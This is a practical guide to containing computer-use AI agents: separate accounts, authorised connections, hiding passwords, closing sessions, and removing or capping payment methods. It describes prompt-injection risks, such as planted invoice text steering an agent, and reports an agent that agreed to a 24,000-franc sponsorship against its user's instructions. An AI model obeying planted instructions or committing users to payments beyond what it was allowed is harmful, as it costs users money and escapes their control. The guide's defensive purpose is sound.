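MXC can also help developers find the smallest workable set of permissions. Its "Learning" mode blocks and logs forbidden actions, while its "Permissive" mode allows and logs them. Learning is safer on a machine with real data. However, these logs cover only the lightest containers on Windows, so they don't yet help with an agent that has its own desktop.

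Companies can also move the agent off the person's computer. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since June 2026, runs agents on Windows machines in Microsoft's cloud. Marcussen (2026), in *Windows 365 for Agents*, explains that an agent takes a machine from a pool, does its task and returns the machine, which the service then resets. Each agent has its own Entra identity, and the logs separate its activity from people's, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026). Administrators can restrict that identity more tightly than an employee's, as TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* notes. In November, Microsoft began previewing a way for these identities to open applications on a company's own network, so the choice of role matters more.

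### Own account, separate account or authorised connection

Sometimes the agent doesn't need a second account because the service offers an authorised connection. The person signs in on the service's own page, reads the permissions an app requests, and approves or refuses them. If they approve, the service gives the app an access token that works only for those permissions, and the person can withdraw it later without changing their password. Many services use the OAuth standard for this.

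The best argument for letting an agent use a person's own account is that the account holds information the agent needs to be useful. Someone who asks an agent to move a flight wants it to find the booking, remember that they prefer the aisle and use their loyalty number. An agent asked to order the same coffee as last time needs the order history, which a new account doesn't have. Some records, such as a person's tax file, exist in only one account. Computertrends' *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* reports that Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot at Microsoft, expects the assistant to be able to control and change whatever he can as a user, though always with permission. Using the person's own account also takes no extra setup.

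If an agent relies on permission, one bad approval can expose everything in the account. A separate account limits that damage and makes orders easier to trace, because every order in it came from the agent or from someone using its login. It is also easy to shut. If an attacker takes control of an agent with its own identity, the security team can block that identity while the employee keeps working.

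An authorised connection can keep much of the convenience of the person's own account while limiting what the agent can do there. For example, the agent can read the person's real calendar without being able to delete anything from it. Unlike a click, the app's request usually has a name, such as "read events", which the service can check against the token. But the service decides which permissions exist. Many shops offer no such connection, and a mail service might not offer permission to read one folder without permission to read them all.

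Restricting a connection also doesn't protect an account if the agent can reach it another way. If a person grants an agent read-only access to their calendar but runs it in a browser where they're signed in to that calendar, the agent can still delete events by clicking.

For most high-risk workflows, a narrow connection is best if the service offers one, followed by a separate account. For the supplies agent, that probably means a limited seat in the company's account at the shop, which may keep the negotiated prices without giving the agent other users' permissions. Using the person's own account makes sense when the task depends on records that exist only there. The person should then stay present, remove what they can from the account and take the final step themselves.

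### When separation isn't allowed or doesn't last

Some sites permit only one account per person, and some forbid automated use from any account. Anthropic leaves it to users to respect these restrictions. GitHub, for example, has long allowed a person one free personal account and one free "machine account" for automated tasks, as long as a human sets it up and takes responsibility for it. It's worth searching a site's terms for "one account", "automated" and "bot" before registering. Permission to open a second account doesn't include permission to automate it. Banks also have rules about who may use a login.

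The appeals court's decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned anti-hacking laws, so a site may still close an account that breaks its terms. Quietly opening a second account is a poor plan, since Wang's experiment showed that agents' typing and mouse movements can identify them as agents. If the site links the two accounts, the person could lose their own as well. Where the rules forbid a second account, the remaining options are a business seat, an authorised connection or doing the task by hand.

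A new account also has no history. The supplies agent can't look up which toner the office bought in March, and any loyalty points or pending returns stay in the old account. A person can instead give the agent a list of product codes with a maximum quantity for each. The list takes ten minutes to write, and a request for "2 of item 4471" leaves less room for error than one for "the usual toner". A list works less well for tasks such as choosing a gift or planning a holiday, where most of what the agent needs is in the history.

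The agent's separate accounts can also become linked to the person's own. Single sign-on, which lets one login open many sites, is a common cause. If someone creates the agent's shop account with a "Sign in with Google" button and their personal Google account, the agent's browser may end up signed in to Google as them, with access to their mailbox. Registering with the agent's own email address avoids this. Browser synchronisation, a password-manager extension or a personal Microsoft account on the agent's Windows user can have the same effect. To check for these, the person can open the agent's browser and visit their usual mail site and the list of saved passwords. The mail site should ask for a login, and the list should contain nothing personal.

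Some roles are too broad to restrict an agent much. A small shop's business account may offer only "member" and "administrator", and the member role may include ordering anything in the catalogue. An approval step or a spending limit, if the site has one, can partly make up for this. The user can also give the agent a copy of the data instead of the account. An agent summarising last quarter's spending can work from an exported spreadsheet with the names removed, without any access to the purchasing system.

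Reusing an agent's account for a second task can make it dangerous. Suppose the office manager also has the supplies agent read invoices that arrive by email, and gives its account access to the mailbox. Anyone can then send text to an agent that can spend money. If one agent reads invoices and another buys supplies, using separate accounts, each without the other's access, an instruction hidden in an invoice can't directly trigger an order. It could still mislead the first agent about the invoice's contents, so a person should check anything that passes between the two.

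Sharing an agent between people causes a related problem. Microsoft points out that one agent at a company may serve readers, operators and administrators, so what it may do depends on who is asking. If the agent has administrator access, a user with read-only access may be able to get it to make a change for them. A separate agent account for each role prevents this if people can use only the agent that matches their own access.

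Creating a separate account for every task would soon become unmanageable for a company with hundreds of tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let tasks share an account when they use the same site, need the same permissions and have the same responsible person. For example, reordering toner and reordering paper can share an account, but reading invoices needs another, even if the same person is responsible for all three tasks.

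## Signing the agent in and ending its access

Once the supplies agent has its own account at the shop, a person has to sign it in without showing it the password, then end its access after the order is placed. How the person signs the agent in determines what they have to shut down afterwards.

### Keeping the password from the model

Typing the password into the request is the easiest way to sign the agent in, but it is also the worst. The password becomes part of the conversation, where a prompt injection could get the agent to copy it onto another site. Anyone who obtains it can start new sessions long after the task has ended. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into a conversation. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a shared login leaves a gap in accountability.

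The person can instead sign in and then hand over the browser. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the agent pauses at the login page. Another model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the person can inspect the web address and the live page. The person then types the username and password into a separate form, which sends them straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see these details and ChatGPT doesn't store them.

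When an agent works in an ordinary browser, the person has to hide the password from it themselves. Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs it is using. The person should stop the agent, sign in and check that the password is no longer on the page before letting the agent continue. It's best to decline the browser's offer to save the password and to leave "keep me signed in" unticked, since that option usually makes the session last longer.

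Some products avoid the login page by using a session that is already open. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the Codex Chrome extension for tasks that need the person's own Chrome profile and signed-in session. This also hides the password from the agent, but the agent then works in the person's everyday profile, which a separate account is meant to prevent.

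A password manager can also fill in the login. MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) reported the launch of one such product in July. It is still in beta, and it works only on Macs with a paid Claude plan, according to Anthropic. 1Password describes how it works:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login, sometimes with a short reason.
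2. 1Password shows the person which login it would release, and the person approves it, picks another or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form and submits it.
4. 1Password reports success or failure. If the form didn't go through, it clears the fields before Claude looks again.

Claude receives the login's title, username and saved websites, but not the password or one-time code. 1Password fills a login only on a site that matches the saved address, so it won't fill one on a convincing fake page. While Claude is controlling a tab, 1Password also removes its buttons from the page so that Claude can't click them.

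Anthropic says that access under this arrangement ends when the task is complete. The access that ends is Claude's access to the login held in 1Password. By then, the shop has issued a session cookie, which 1Password doesn't control. 1Password lists as an accepted risk that Claude's own safeguards govern what it does on the site after sign-in.

An authorised connection uses an access token, so the agent doesn't need the login page. The program that runs the agent can attach the token to requests without showing it to the model. IDPro, an association for people who manage digital identities, says that before tokens became common, website operators would ask for users' credentials, log in on their behalf and take whatever data the operators thought necessary. Giving a computer-use agent a full login resembles that older practice.

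NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and that people often leave tokens in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Tokens rarely help an agent that has to click through an ordinary website, because services generally accept them through an API and not at the login page.

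| Sign-in method | What it keeps from the model | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Person signs in and hands over | Password and codes, if the agent isn't watching | Everything the account allows |
| Password manager fills the form | Password and codes, but not the username | Everything the account allows |
| Program holds a limited token | The token | Only what the token permits |

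Once a person or a password manager fills in the login form, the session has all the account's rights, regardless of the task. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie left in ChatGPT's cloud browser is enough to get into an account without the password or the second factor.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile. The agent can't leak a password it never saw, and some sites require the password again before anyone can change the contact email or add a user.

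### What expires separately

Ending one kind of access often leaves another working. For example, changing a password may not close sessions that are already open, and deleting a browser doesn't end the session on the shop's servers.

| Kind of access | What ends it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A person disables it, or its end date passes | Access tokens issued earlier, until they expire |
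| Password | A person changes it | Open sessions on some sites, and connected apps |
| Session cookie | Signing out, or the site's time limit | Sessions in other browsers, and tokens |
| Access token | Its own time limit, often minutes or hours | The refresh token, which can fetch a new one |
| Refresh token | Revocation, or a longer time limit | The current access token, until it expires |
| Connected-app permission | A person removes the app | The ordinary login, and sometimes the current access token |
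| Hosted browser | Closing it, or the provider's timeout | Saved sign-ins, and any copied cookie |

A refresh token is easy to overlook, but it may let an app fetch new access tokens for weeks without asking anyone, even if each access token lasts only an hour. NHIMG, an industry group focused on software identities, advises handling refresh tokens more strictly because they can give an attacker more time.

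Revoking access doesn't always take effect immediately. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a chapter on the sign-in software Keycloak, explains that apps can check a token themselves without contacting the server that issued it. This saves time, but an app may keep accepting a token after the session behind it has ended. If a token lasts 60 minutes and someone ends the session after 10, such an app could accept it for another 50. IDPro prefers revocation in real time and recommends short token lifetimes to organisations that can't revoke access that quickly. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* reported that NIST's draft guidelines on protecting tokens described poor validation and revocation as a serious continuing risk. NIST (2026) finalised the guidelines in September 2026.

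The site decides how long a session cookie gives access. NIST's guidelines distinguish a limit on inactivity from a limit on the whole session. An agent that keeps clicking won't trigger the inactivity limit, so only the overall limit will stop it. Some sites may also tie a cookie to a key on the device, which makes a stolen copy harder to use elsewhere but doesn't restrict an agent working in the original browser.

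Hosted browsers vary in what they keep. ChatGPT's cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. If the office manager uses it to order toner and then asks it to compare hotel prices, it may still be signed in to the shop while it reads hotel pages written by strangers.

### A closing procedure

The person responsible for the account should end the agent's access themselves, because the agent's report that it has signed out isn't proof that it has. The agent also shouldn't need the account's security settings for any other task.

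1. Stop the agent and cancel any scheduled runs.
2. In a different browser, open the account's security page and sign out of every session.
3. Revoke the agent's tokens and remove its connected apps, along with any that nobody recognises.
4. Reload an account page in the agent's browser and check that the site asks for a login. Try any old token on a harmless request and check that the service refuses it.
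5. Save any records worth keeping, then destroy the agent's environment by deleting the virtual machine or closing the hosted browser and clearing its saved data. Downloaded files need separate attention.
6. Disable the account, or suspend it until the next run.

Ending access starts with stopping the agent, because a running agent may be able to sign in again. 1Password, for example, can hold an approved login until the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass.

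The person should use a different browser for the sign-out because signing out in the agent's browser usually deletes the cookie there. The login page would then appear in step 4 even if a stolen copy of the cookie still worked. Deleting the agent's browser before the check makes the check impossible. Disabling the account before the check could hide a live session that starts working again when someone re-enables the account.

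If the site still accepts the old session, the person should change the password, disable the account immediately and ask the site for help. If a service still accepts an old token, they should test the token again after its stated lifetime, since revocation may not take effect immediately. If a site has no button for signing out everywhere, changing the password may have the same effect, and step 4 will show whether it did.

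In ChatGPT, the user can clear cloud browser data for one site or all sites under Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data > Cookies. OpenAI's help page for the older ChatGPT agent recommended reviewing app permissions regularly, because clearing cookies doesn't disconnect an app.

People are most likely to forget the procedure when a task fails, because they are busy working out what went wrong. OpenAI recommends that developers who rent a hosted browser set a session timeout and close the session even if the run fails. If that cleanup fails too, they should check the provider's dashboard. OpenAI's sample programs close the browser in a "finally" block, which is code that runs whether or not the task hits an error.

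That code won't run if the computer loses power, so the provider should enforce the timeout. Someone who doesn't write code can set an end date on the account if the site offers one. A calendar reminder is a weaker substitute, because access stays open if the person ignores it.

Timeouts can also interrupt legitimate work. If a timeout cuts the agent off halfway through checkout, the person should check the shop's order history before starting again, or the office may receive two deliveries. For a task that normally takes 20 minutes, a one-hour timeout leaves room for a slow website without keeping access open overnight.

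### How much exposure this removes

Suppose the supplies agent runs once a month and needs an hour each time. Access that stays open all year lasts:

24 × 365 = 8,760 hours

Twelve separate one-hour sessions last:

12 × 1 = 12 hours

The short sessions therefore leave access open for 1/730 of the time, a reduction of about 99.9%.

Short sessions also limit how long stolen access is useful. A cookie stolen at a random moment will work for another 4,380 hours on average if the agent has continuous access for a year, but for 30 minutes on average if the session lasts one hour. Both figures assume that the cookie works on the thief's computer and that the site refuses it once access is supposed to end.

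A single failed closing can undo much of this. If one of the 12 sessions stays open until its cookie expires after 30 days, the year's total becomes:

11 × 1 + 30 × 24 = 731 hours

That is about 61 times the planned exposure, and it explains why the closing procedure has to cover failed tasks.

Shorter access does little to prevent harm during a session. The agent works for 12 hours a year under either arrangement, and that is when it reads any planted instructions. Closing the account ends access for the other 8,748 hours, when the agent is idle but someone could still misuse its access. An hour is long enough to send a private file or place a bad order, so the account still needs a limited role and a person to confirm risky steps.

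An attacker can also use a short session to create access that outlasts it, for example by connecting another app, changing the recovery address or adding a rule that forwards email. The closing procedure therefore removes unfamiliar apps, and the person should check the recovery details and forwarding rules then too.

Reducing the hours of access may not reduce losses in proportion. NIST says that the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens have caused many substantial security incidents, but it doesn't estimate how many of them shorter-lived access would have prevented. There is no direct measurement of this effect for computer-use agents.

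If signing in and closing down take 10 minutes a month, the office manager spends two hours a year on them. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour would need 24 sign-ins a day, and nobody would do that carefully for long. NIST warns that frequent approval requests cause similar carelessness, which attackers already exploit by flooding people with login prompts. A read-only token that renews itself until a fixed end date is more realistic for such an agent, though anyone who steals the refresh token will have longer to use it.

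### Lasting identity or access for one task

An agent's identity is the name or number that other systems use to recognise it and record what it does. If the supplies agent loses its access after every order, there are arguments both for ending its identity too and for keeping it for years.

A long-lived agent can accumulate permissions it no longer needs. It may get access to a mailbox for one job and a customer list for another, and nobody remembers to remove either. Temporary identities avoid this by tying permissions to the current task, so they end when the task does. Some systems also create and delete agents too quickly for lasting credentials to be practical. NIST says that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials and permissions.

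Auditors need a lasting way to identify each agent. If the office finds one wrong order in March and another in October, it will want to know whether the same agent placed both and who was responsible for that agent. This is hard to tell if the agent had a new name each month, with no link between them. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

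In February 2026, NIST asked the public whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It received more than 600 responses. In October, Booth and three co-authors set out NIST's ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

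These principles allow an agent to keep a permanent identity while its permissions for each task expire, as long as the identity carries no permissions of its own. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that identity and permissions can be separate because knowing which agent made a request doesn't establish that it was allowed to make it.

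For example, the office could keep a permanent record for its supplies agent that lists the office manager as the person responsible. On December 7, the agent gets permission to spend up to $200 at one shop between 9:00 and 10:00. The permission then ends, but the agent's name stays in the log beside the order. Someone who later obtains only the name can't buy anything with it, and an auditor can still find every order the agent placed. A new identifier for each run would work just as well if a lasting record connected it to the agent and the office manager.

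So the combination can satisfy both aims, provided the permissions actually end. If the system renews them automatically without checking whether the task is still going, the agent effectively has permanent access.

Separating identity from permissions is harder on ordinary websites, because the account usually provides both. The office can approximate this separation by keeping the account, suspending it between runs and recording when each run starts and ends. The shop's log won't show which task an order belongs to, but the office can match orders to runs by time if only one agent uses the account at a time. This is weaker than a permission that the shop itself limits to $200 and one hour.

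Companies that control their own systems can get closer to giving agents separate, short-lived accounts with restricted access. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allows more detailed permissions. Another standard, SCIM, can create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems. For consumers, NIST says work on linking an agent's credentials to a person's identity is still at an early stage.

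NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten of its principles. Its project is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI). A practice guide is due at the end of the project.

In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person had delegated and challenge them afterwards. One of the main gaps they identify is the lack of limits on the combined effect of an agent's permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to look up a customer's record could do so 500 times and copy the whole customer list. An expiry time won't prevent this if the agent can make all 500 lookups before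 its access ends.

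## Removing saved payment methods

A saved payment method is a card, wallet or bank link that a browser, device or merchant stores so that a purchase needs no new payment details. If the shop already has the office's card, the supplies agent can buy the wrong things during its hour of access by clicking "Place order", without needing the card number.

Some agents are supposed to let the user complete payments, but they may not always do so. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the user to finalise a payment, but it could also buy something without permission, and the user is responsible if it does. *Operating Boundaries for Computer and Browser Use*, an individual's online guide, recommends keeping agents off every account with a payment method attached. That is a good rule for research or data entry, but an agent that has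 to buy something needs one limited way to pay, such as a virtual card. The user can still remove the other saved payment methods.

### Where the ability to pay remains

Most people remember the card in the browser and forget several of the others.

| Where it remains | How to remove it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Browser autofill | Delete each card and turn off saving | Click into the card field at a shop and see whether the browser suggests one |
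| Device wallet | Remove the card from the wallet account as well as the device | Open the wallet's website and look for the card |
| Card stored by a merchant | Delete it in the shop's account settings | Fill a basket and stop at the last page before ordering |
| Wallet billing agreement | Cancel the merchant's permission in the wallet's settings | Look for the merchant in the wallet's list of automatic payments |
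| App store | Remove cards and any billing through a phone contract | Open the store's payment page |
| Cloud billing | Close the billing account, or give the agent a role that can't start paid services | Sign in as the agent and try to open billing or start a paid service |
| Gift balance | Spend it, or use an account without one | Look at the balance page and the checkout |
| Pay-later credit | Unlink the lender from the shop and the wallet | See whether the checkout offers instalments without a new application |
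| Invoice terms | Ask the supplier to remove them from the agent's login | See whether the checkout offers payment by invoice |
| Active subscriptions | Cancel each one with the company that bills for it | Find the end date and keep the confirmation email |

A wallet billing agreement is a standing permission for a merchant to charge a wallet such as PayPal. The merchant may never see the card behind the wallet, so the card won't appear among the merchant's saved cards. Gift balances and invoice terms are also easy to miss because neither involves a card.

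A person should do the checkout checks, using the agent's browser and account. They should avoid any "Buy now" button, because it may skip the final page and place a real order.

A company's services can store the same card in several places. When someone buys from the Play store, Google saves their payment details to their Google Account for reuse in other Google purchases. Removing a card from Google Wallet on one device leaves it in the account, according to Google. Subscriptions can also have a backup payment method, and uninstalling an app doesn't cancel its subscription, according to Google's *Manage recurring payments & subscriptions*.

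### Why the shop still has the card

A browser's saved card works like a typing aid. It fills the number into a form, and the shop then has its own copy or something equivalent. Deleting the browser's copy has no effect on the shop's, which typically works like this:

1. The customer enters a card and agrees to let the shop save it.
2. The shop's payment processor, the company that handles its card payments, stores the number and gives the shop a token that stands for it.
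3. The shop keeps the token with the customer's account and displays something like "Visa ending in 4821".
4. At the next order, the shop sends the token to the processor, which charges the card.

Unlike the access tokens that let an app into an account, this token lets the shop charge the card without keeping the full number, which limits what a thief could steal from the shop. It doesn't protect against an agent signed in to the customer's account, because the agent only has to click the button that starts step 4.

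Payment companies distinguish two kinds of charge to a stored card. In a customer-initiated charge, the payer is present, for example at an online checkout. In a merchant-initiated charge, the merchant bills the card under an earlier agreement while the payer is absent, as *Account Updaters and Card‑on‑File (COF)* explains. An order the agent places will probably count as customer-initiated because it comes from the customer's own session.

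Ending the agent's access prevents it from starting more customer-initiated charges, but merchant-initiated charges can continue. Suppose the agent signs up for a $30 monthly paper delivery during its one-hour session at the shop. Even if the office manager closes the session on time, the shop will charge $360 over the next year. Anyone closing an agent's account should check for new subscriptions as well as orders.

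### Replacing the card may not cut off the shop

Cancelling a card and getting a new number often doesn't remove it from every shop that saved it, because card networks run updater services that pass the new details to merchants. According to American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers*, the issuing bank sends the new number and expiry date to the service. Participating merchants then request updates through their own banks and usually have to refresh their records within a few days.

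These services are useful because most people want their phone bill paid when a card expires. According to Visa, its service also handles lost and stolen cards, and accounts that move to Visa from Mastercard, American Express or Discover. J.P. Morgan's *Real-time account updater* can supply new details during the payment itself, not only for subscriptions but also when a cardholder chooses to pay with a stored card. At a shop that uses it, the agent's click could charge a replacement card that nobody had entered there.

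American Banker reports that a handful of Chase customers complained of unauthorised charges on replacement cards soon after the bank cancelled the old ones. Customer support staff often attributed such charges to the updater, while some people who replied to the complaints blamed the bank for not opting the old card out of it. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens.

Banks often enrol cardholders in account updater services automatically. Opting out usually means contacting the bank, and several customers told American Banker that Bank of America doesn't allow it for Visa cards. Members of the credit union KeyPoint have to opt out each card number separately, though its Visa Account Updater service excludes cards replaced because of reported fraud.

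A bank can also tell Visa to stop sending updates to a particular merchant. The merchant can still charge any working card details it already has, and blocking those charges takes a separate stop-payment order.

It's therefore best to start with the merchant. The person should cancel subscriptions, delete the stored card and end any wallet agreement before replacing the card. If the merchant offers no delete button, the person can ask the merchant to remove the card and ask the bank to block both card updates and payments.

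### Turning off card and password saving

In Chrome, a person can open the profile menu, select "Payment methods", delete each card and turn off "Save and fill payment methods". Cards saved in Google Pay must be deleted in Google Pay, because clearing Chrome's autofill data does not remove them, according to Google's *Add, edit, or delete payment & address info you saved in Chrome*.

Chrome can save card security codes too, so an agent may still be able to pay at a shop that requires the code. Turning off "Save security codes" removes all saved codes from the Google Account and its devices. Mozilla says Firefox doesn't save the code, and that its card setting is under "Forms and Autofill".

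Saved passwords matter because a browser that can fill in a PayPal login gives the agent access to the cards in PayPal. An administrator can stop the browser from saving passwords and payment methods by using managed policies, which are settings that the browser's user can't change.

| Browser | To stop card autofill | To stop password saving | To limit synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Set AutofillCreditCardEnabled to false | Set PasswordManagerEnabled to false | Set SyncDisabled to true |
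| Edge | Set AutofillCreditCardEnabled to false | Set PasswordManagerEnabled to false | Add "edgeWallet" and "passwords" to SyncTypesListDisabled |
| Firefox | Set AutofillCreditCardEnabled to false | Set OfferToSaveLogins to false | Set DisableAccounts to true |

According to Microsoft's *Enable saving passwords to the password manager*, turning off password saving in Edge doesn't stop people from using passwords the browser has already saved, so someone has to delete those. Edge's card policy also stops suggestions for pay-later credit, but according to Microsoft's *Enable AutoFill for payment instruments*, it doesn't apply to a profile signed in with a Microsoft account. The password policy doesn't either, so the agent's Edge profile should stay signed out.

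Chrome policies can apply to a user or a browser. According to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*, user policies don't apply if someone signs in with a personal Gmail account, while policies for an enrolled browser apply without any sign-in. Setting policies on the browser is therefore safer for an agent. Google's "Payment methods" policy only controls whether websites can check for saved payment methods, and doesn't delete them.

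Firefox has a stricter password setting, *PasswordManagerEnabled*, which stops users from opening the password manager when set to false. Another policy, *SanitizeOnShutdown*, can clear cookies and active logins whenever Firefox closes, according to Mozilla's *Firefox policy reference*. This helps because a browser still signed in to a shop can use the card stored there.

Setting names change, so it's worth checking which settings the browser has applied. Chromium's *[EnterprisePolicy] Migrate policies to AutofillSettings*, a change to the code Chrome is built on, treats AutofillCreditCardEnabled as outdated but keeps it working. The replacement setting can block payment autofill on particular sites.

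An administrator can check Chrome's settings by typing chrome://policy into the address bar. A US defence checklist uses this page to check card autofill (STIG Viewer, 2025). In its equivalent check for passwords, the browser fails if PasswordManagerEnabled is missing from the list or isn't set to false. A pass only means that the browser has the right setting, and the shop may still have the card saved.

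### How a card comes back

A removed card can get saved again the next time someone pays. If the office manager takes over at checkout and types in the company card, Chrome may offer to save it in Google Pay, and the shop may have an already ticked box for saving it. The manager should decline Chrome's offer, untick the box, and check the shop's payment page after the order goes through. If the card is there, the manager should delete it, because the agent could otherwise use it for a later purchase.

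Synchronisation can also restore a card. If the agent's browser profile is signed in to the manager's personal account, a card saved on the manager's phone may appear there too. The manager should sign the profile out before deleting anything, because some deletions also affect their other devices. The defence checklist requires administrators to turn off Chrome synchronisation completely and prevent users from turning it back on (STIG Viewer, *Google Data Synchronization must be disabled*, 2025). An administrator who wants to keep bookmarks synchronised can exclude only "autofill" data, which also excludes payments, as Chromium's source code (2013) shows.

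Some services require a card on every account. According to Google's *Remove a payment method*, a Google billing account with automatic payments must always have a primary payment method, so the user has to assign another before removing the current one. A prepaid plan that doesn't renew, if the service offers one, limits the loss to the money already paid. Otherwise, the company can keep the card under an administrator's login and give the agent a role without billing rights.

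Hiding the billing page may not stop an agent from spending money. An agent that can't see the card may still start a cloud server that costs $5 an hour. If nobody notices for a week, the bill is $840. The agent's role should also exclude starting paid services, or the service should cap the agent's usage. An email alert helps only if someone reads it in time.

### Commitments without a card

Removing every payment method doesn't prevent an agent from promising to pay. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, asked an agent to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent searched for people connected with the event, sent them text messages and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. It agreed, against his instructions, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000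 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

Deleting Heyneman's saved cards wouldn't have helped, because his agent didn't need a card to promise a payment. He couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend, though he might have had to pay something anyway. It isn't clear whether the agent's promise was legally binding.

Heyneman used Tasklet, a service for automating work with agents. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*). Clearer instructions might have helped, but The Star also reports a firmer remedy from Lee: let an agent draft any number of emails, but prevent it from sending any without the user's approval.

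A computer-use agent can make similar commitments by accepting a quote, agreeing to a contract or booking a room with a cancellation fee. The supplies agent could place an order by writing "Yes, please send 50 boxes" in a supplier's chat window. If the supplier sends invoices after delivery, the office may not notice the order until the boxes arrive.

The office can reduce this risk by giving the agent no way to send messages, or by letting it only save drafts for a person to send. It can also tell its suppliers in writing that it honors only orders with a purchase order number, and have the office manager issue those numbers. A supplier might still ship without one, but the office would have a better case for returning the goods.

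## Paying when the task requires a purchase

After the office manager has removed every saved card, the supplies agent can add toner to a basket but can't pay for it. The manager can allow the purchase in several ways, listed here roughly from the least the agent can spend to the most, although a payment token's limit is whatever the customer approves.

| Way to pay | The most the agent can spend | Main weakness |
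|---|---|---|
| A person completes the checkout | Nothing | Someone has to be there and read the order |
| Single-use virtual card | The cap, in one charge | Refuses a legitimate second charge |
| Merchant-locked virtual card | The cap, at one shop | Allows repeated charges up to the cap |
| Separate account with a small balance | The whole balance, usually at any shop | Depends on nothing refilling the account |
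| Agent payment token | The limit the customer approved | Few agents and shops support it yet |

### Letting a person complete the checkout

The agent fills the basket and stops. The manager then opens the basket on the shop's own page, enters a card and places the order. ConsumerAffairs recommends reviewing the seller, the exact item, the quantity, the total price and the payment method. It's better to read these on the checkout page than in the agent's summary, because the summary may repeat any mistake the agent made.

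For occasional purchases, completing the checkout by hand is probably the best option. At five minutes an order, 12 orders a year take an hour, and maintaining a spending cap could easily take as long. Manual checkout works less well when an agent buys something every day, because the person is likely to stop reading the orders, or when tickets go on sale in the middle of the night.

Some people give the agent their ordinary card number instead. That exposes the card's whole credit limit, and the bank may refuse the payment anyway. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers its customers gave them. Agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

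### Virtual cards

A virtual card draws on an ordinary account or credit line, but its number has its own rules. The card's issuer refuses any payment request that breaks them, and the agent can't change them from the shop's website. A single-use card stops working after one charge, while a merchant-locked card keeps working at one shop until it reaches its cap or expiry date. Issuers differ in which of these limits they offer.

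For the supplies agent, the manager could set up a card like this:

1. Add up the largest order the agent should place, including tax and delivery.
2. Create a card with a cap just above that amount. Apply the cap to the card's total spending, because a cap on each charge would allow many charges.
3. Lock the card to the shop, and set it to expire soon after the shop should have charged it.
4. Stop the agent and enter the card in its account at the shop, so that the number doesn't appear in a screenshot.
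5. Turn on an alert for every charge, and send it to a mailbox the agent can't open.
6. Compare the charge with the order, and close the card once the right goods have arrived.

The fourth step deliberately leaves one saved card at the shop, but the agent can't spend more than its cap.

Sometimes the card comes through the agent's own service. Stripe, a payments company, completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, according to PYMNTS, but merchants say it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. Customers should find out who the cardholder is before relying on such a card. If the issuer gave it to the agent's developer, the developer may hold the cardholder's legal rights.

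### A separate account with a small balance

Aaron Painter, who runs the company Nametag, suggests opening a dedicated checking account with a limited balance and turning on real-time alerts, Kiplinger reports. The balance limits the agent's total spending, including subscriptions and purchases at different shops. The account is useful when the bank doesn't offer virtual cards.

The limit works only if money can't flow in automatically, so the account should have overdrafts and automatic top-ups switched off and shouldn't be linked to a savings account. A person should refill it by hand after checking what the agent bought. Someone who adds $200 every month without checking could lose $2,400 in a year.

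The agent should have the account's card but not its online banking login. Depending on the bank, someone with the login may be able to add a payee, change the postal address or apply for a loan, so the balance no longer limits the damage.

Some financial companies offer accounts made for agents. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes Robinhood's version, which isolates the agent's funds, sets limits and includes a kill switch. Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer, so the account should hold only what the customer could afford to lose.

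### How spending caps fail

A $30 monthly subscription can continue for years on a card with a $200 cap if the cap resets each month. A single-use card blocks the second payment, but the customer may still owe the money and the merchant could bill them for it.

Hotels, car-hire firms and fuel stations often place a hold on a card for more than the final price. If a room costs $180 and the hotel also holds $100 against damage, a card with a $200 cap will be declined. Raising the cap to $280 allows the booking but also lets the agent spend the extra $80, so the card should be locked to the hotel. If the account has a small balance, the hold may leave too little for other payments. Some merchants can also collect more than they first requested, for example to add a tip, so the final charge may exceed the cap if the issuer checks it only at the start.

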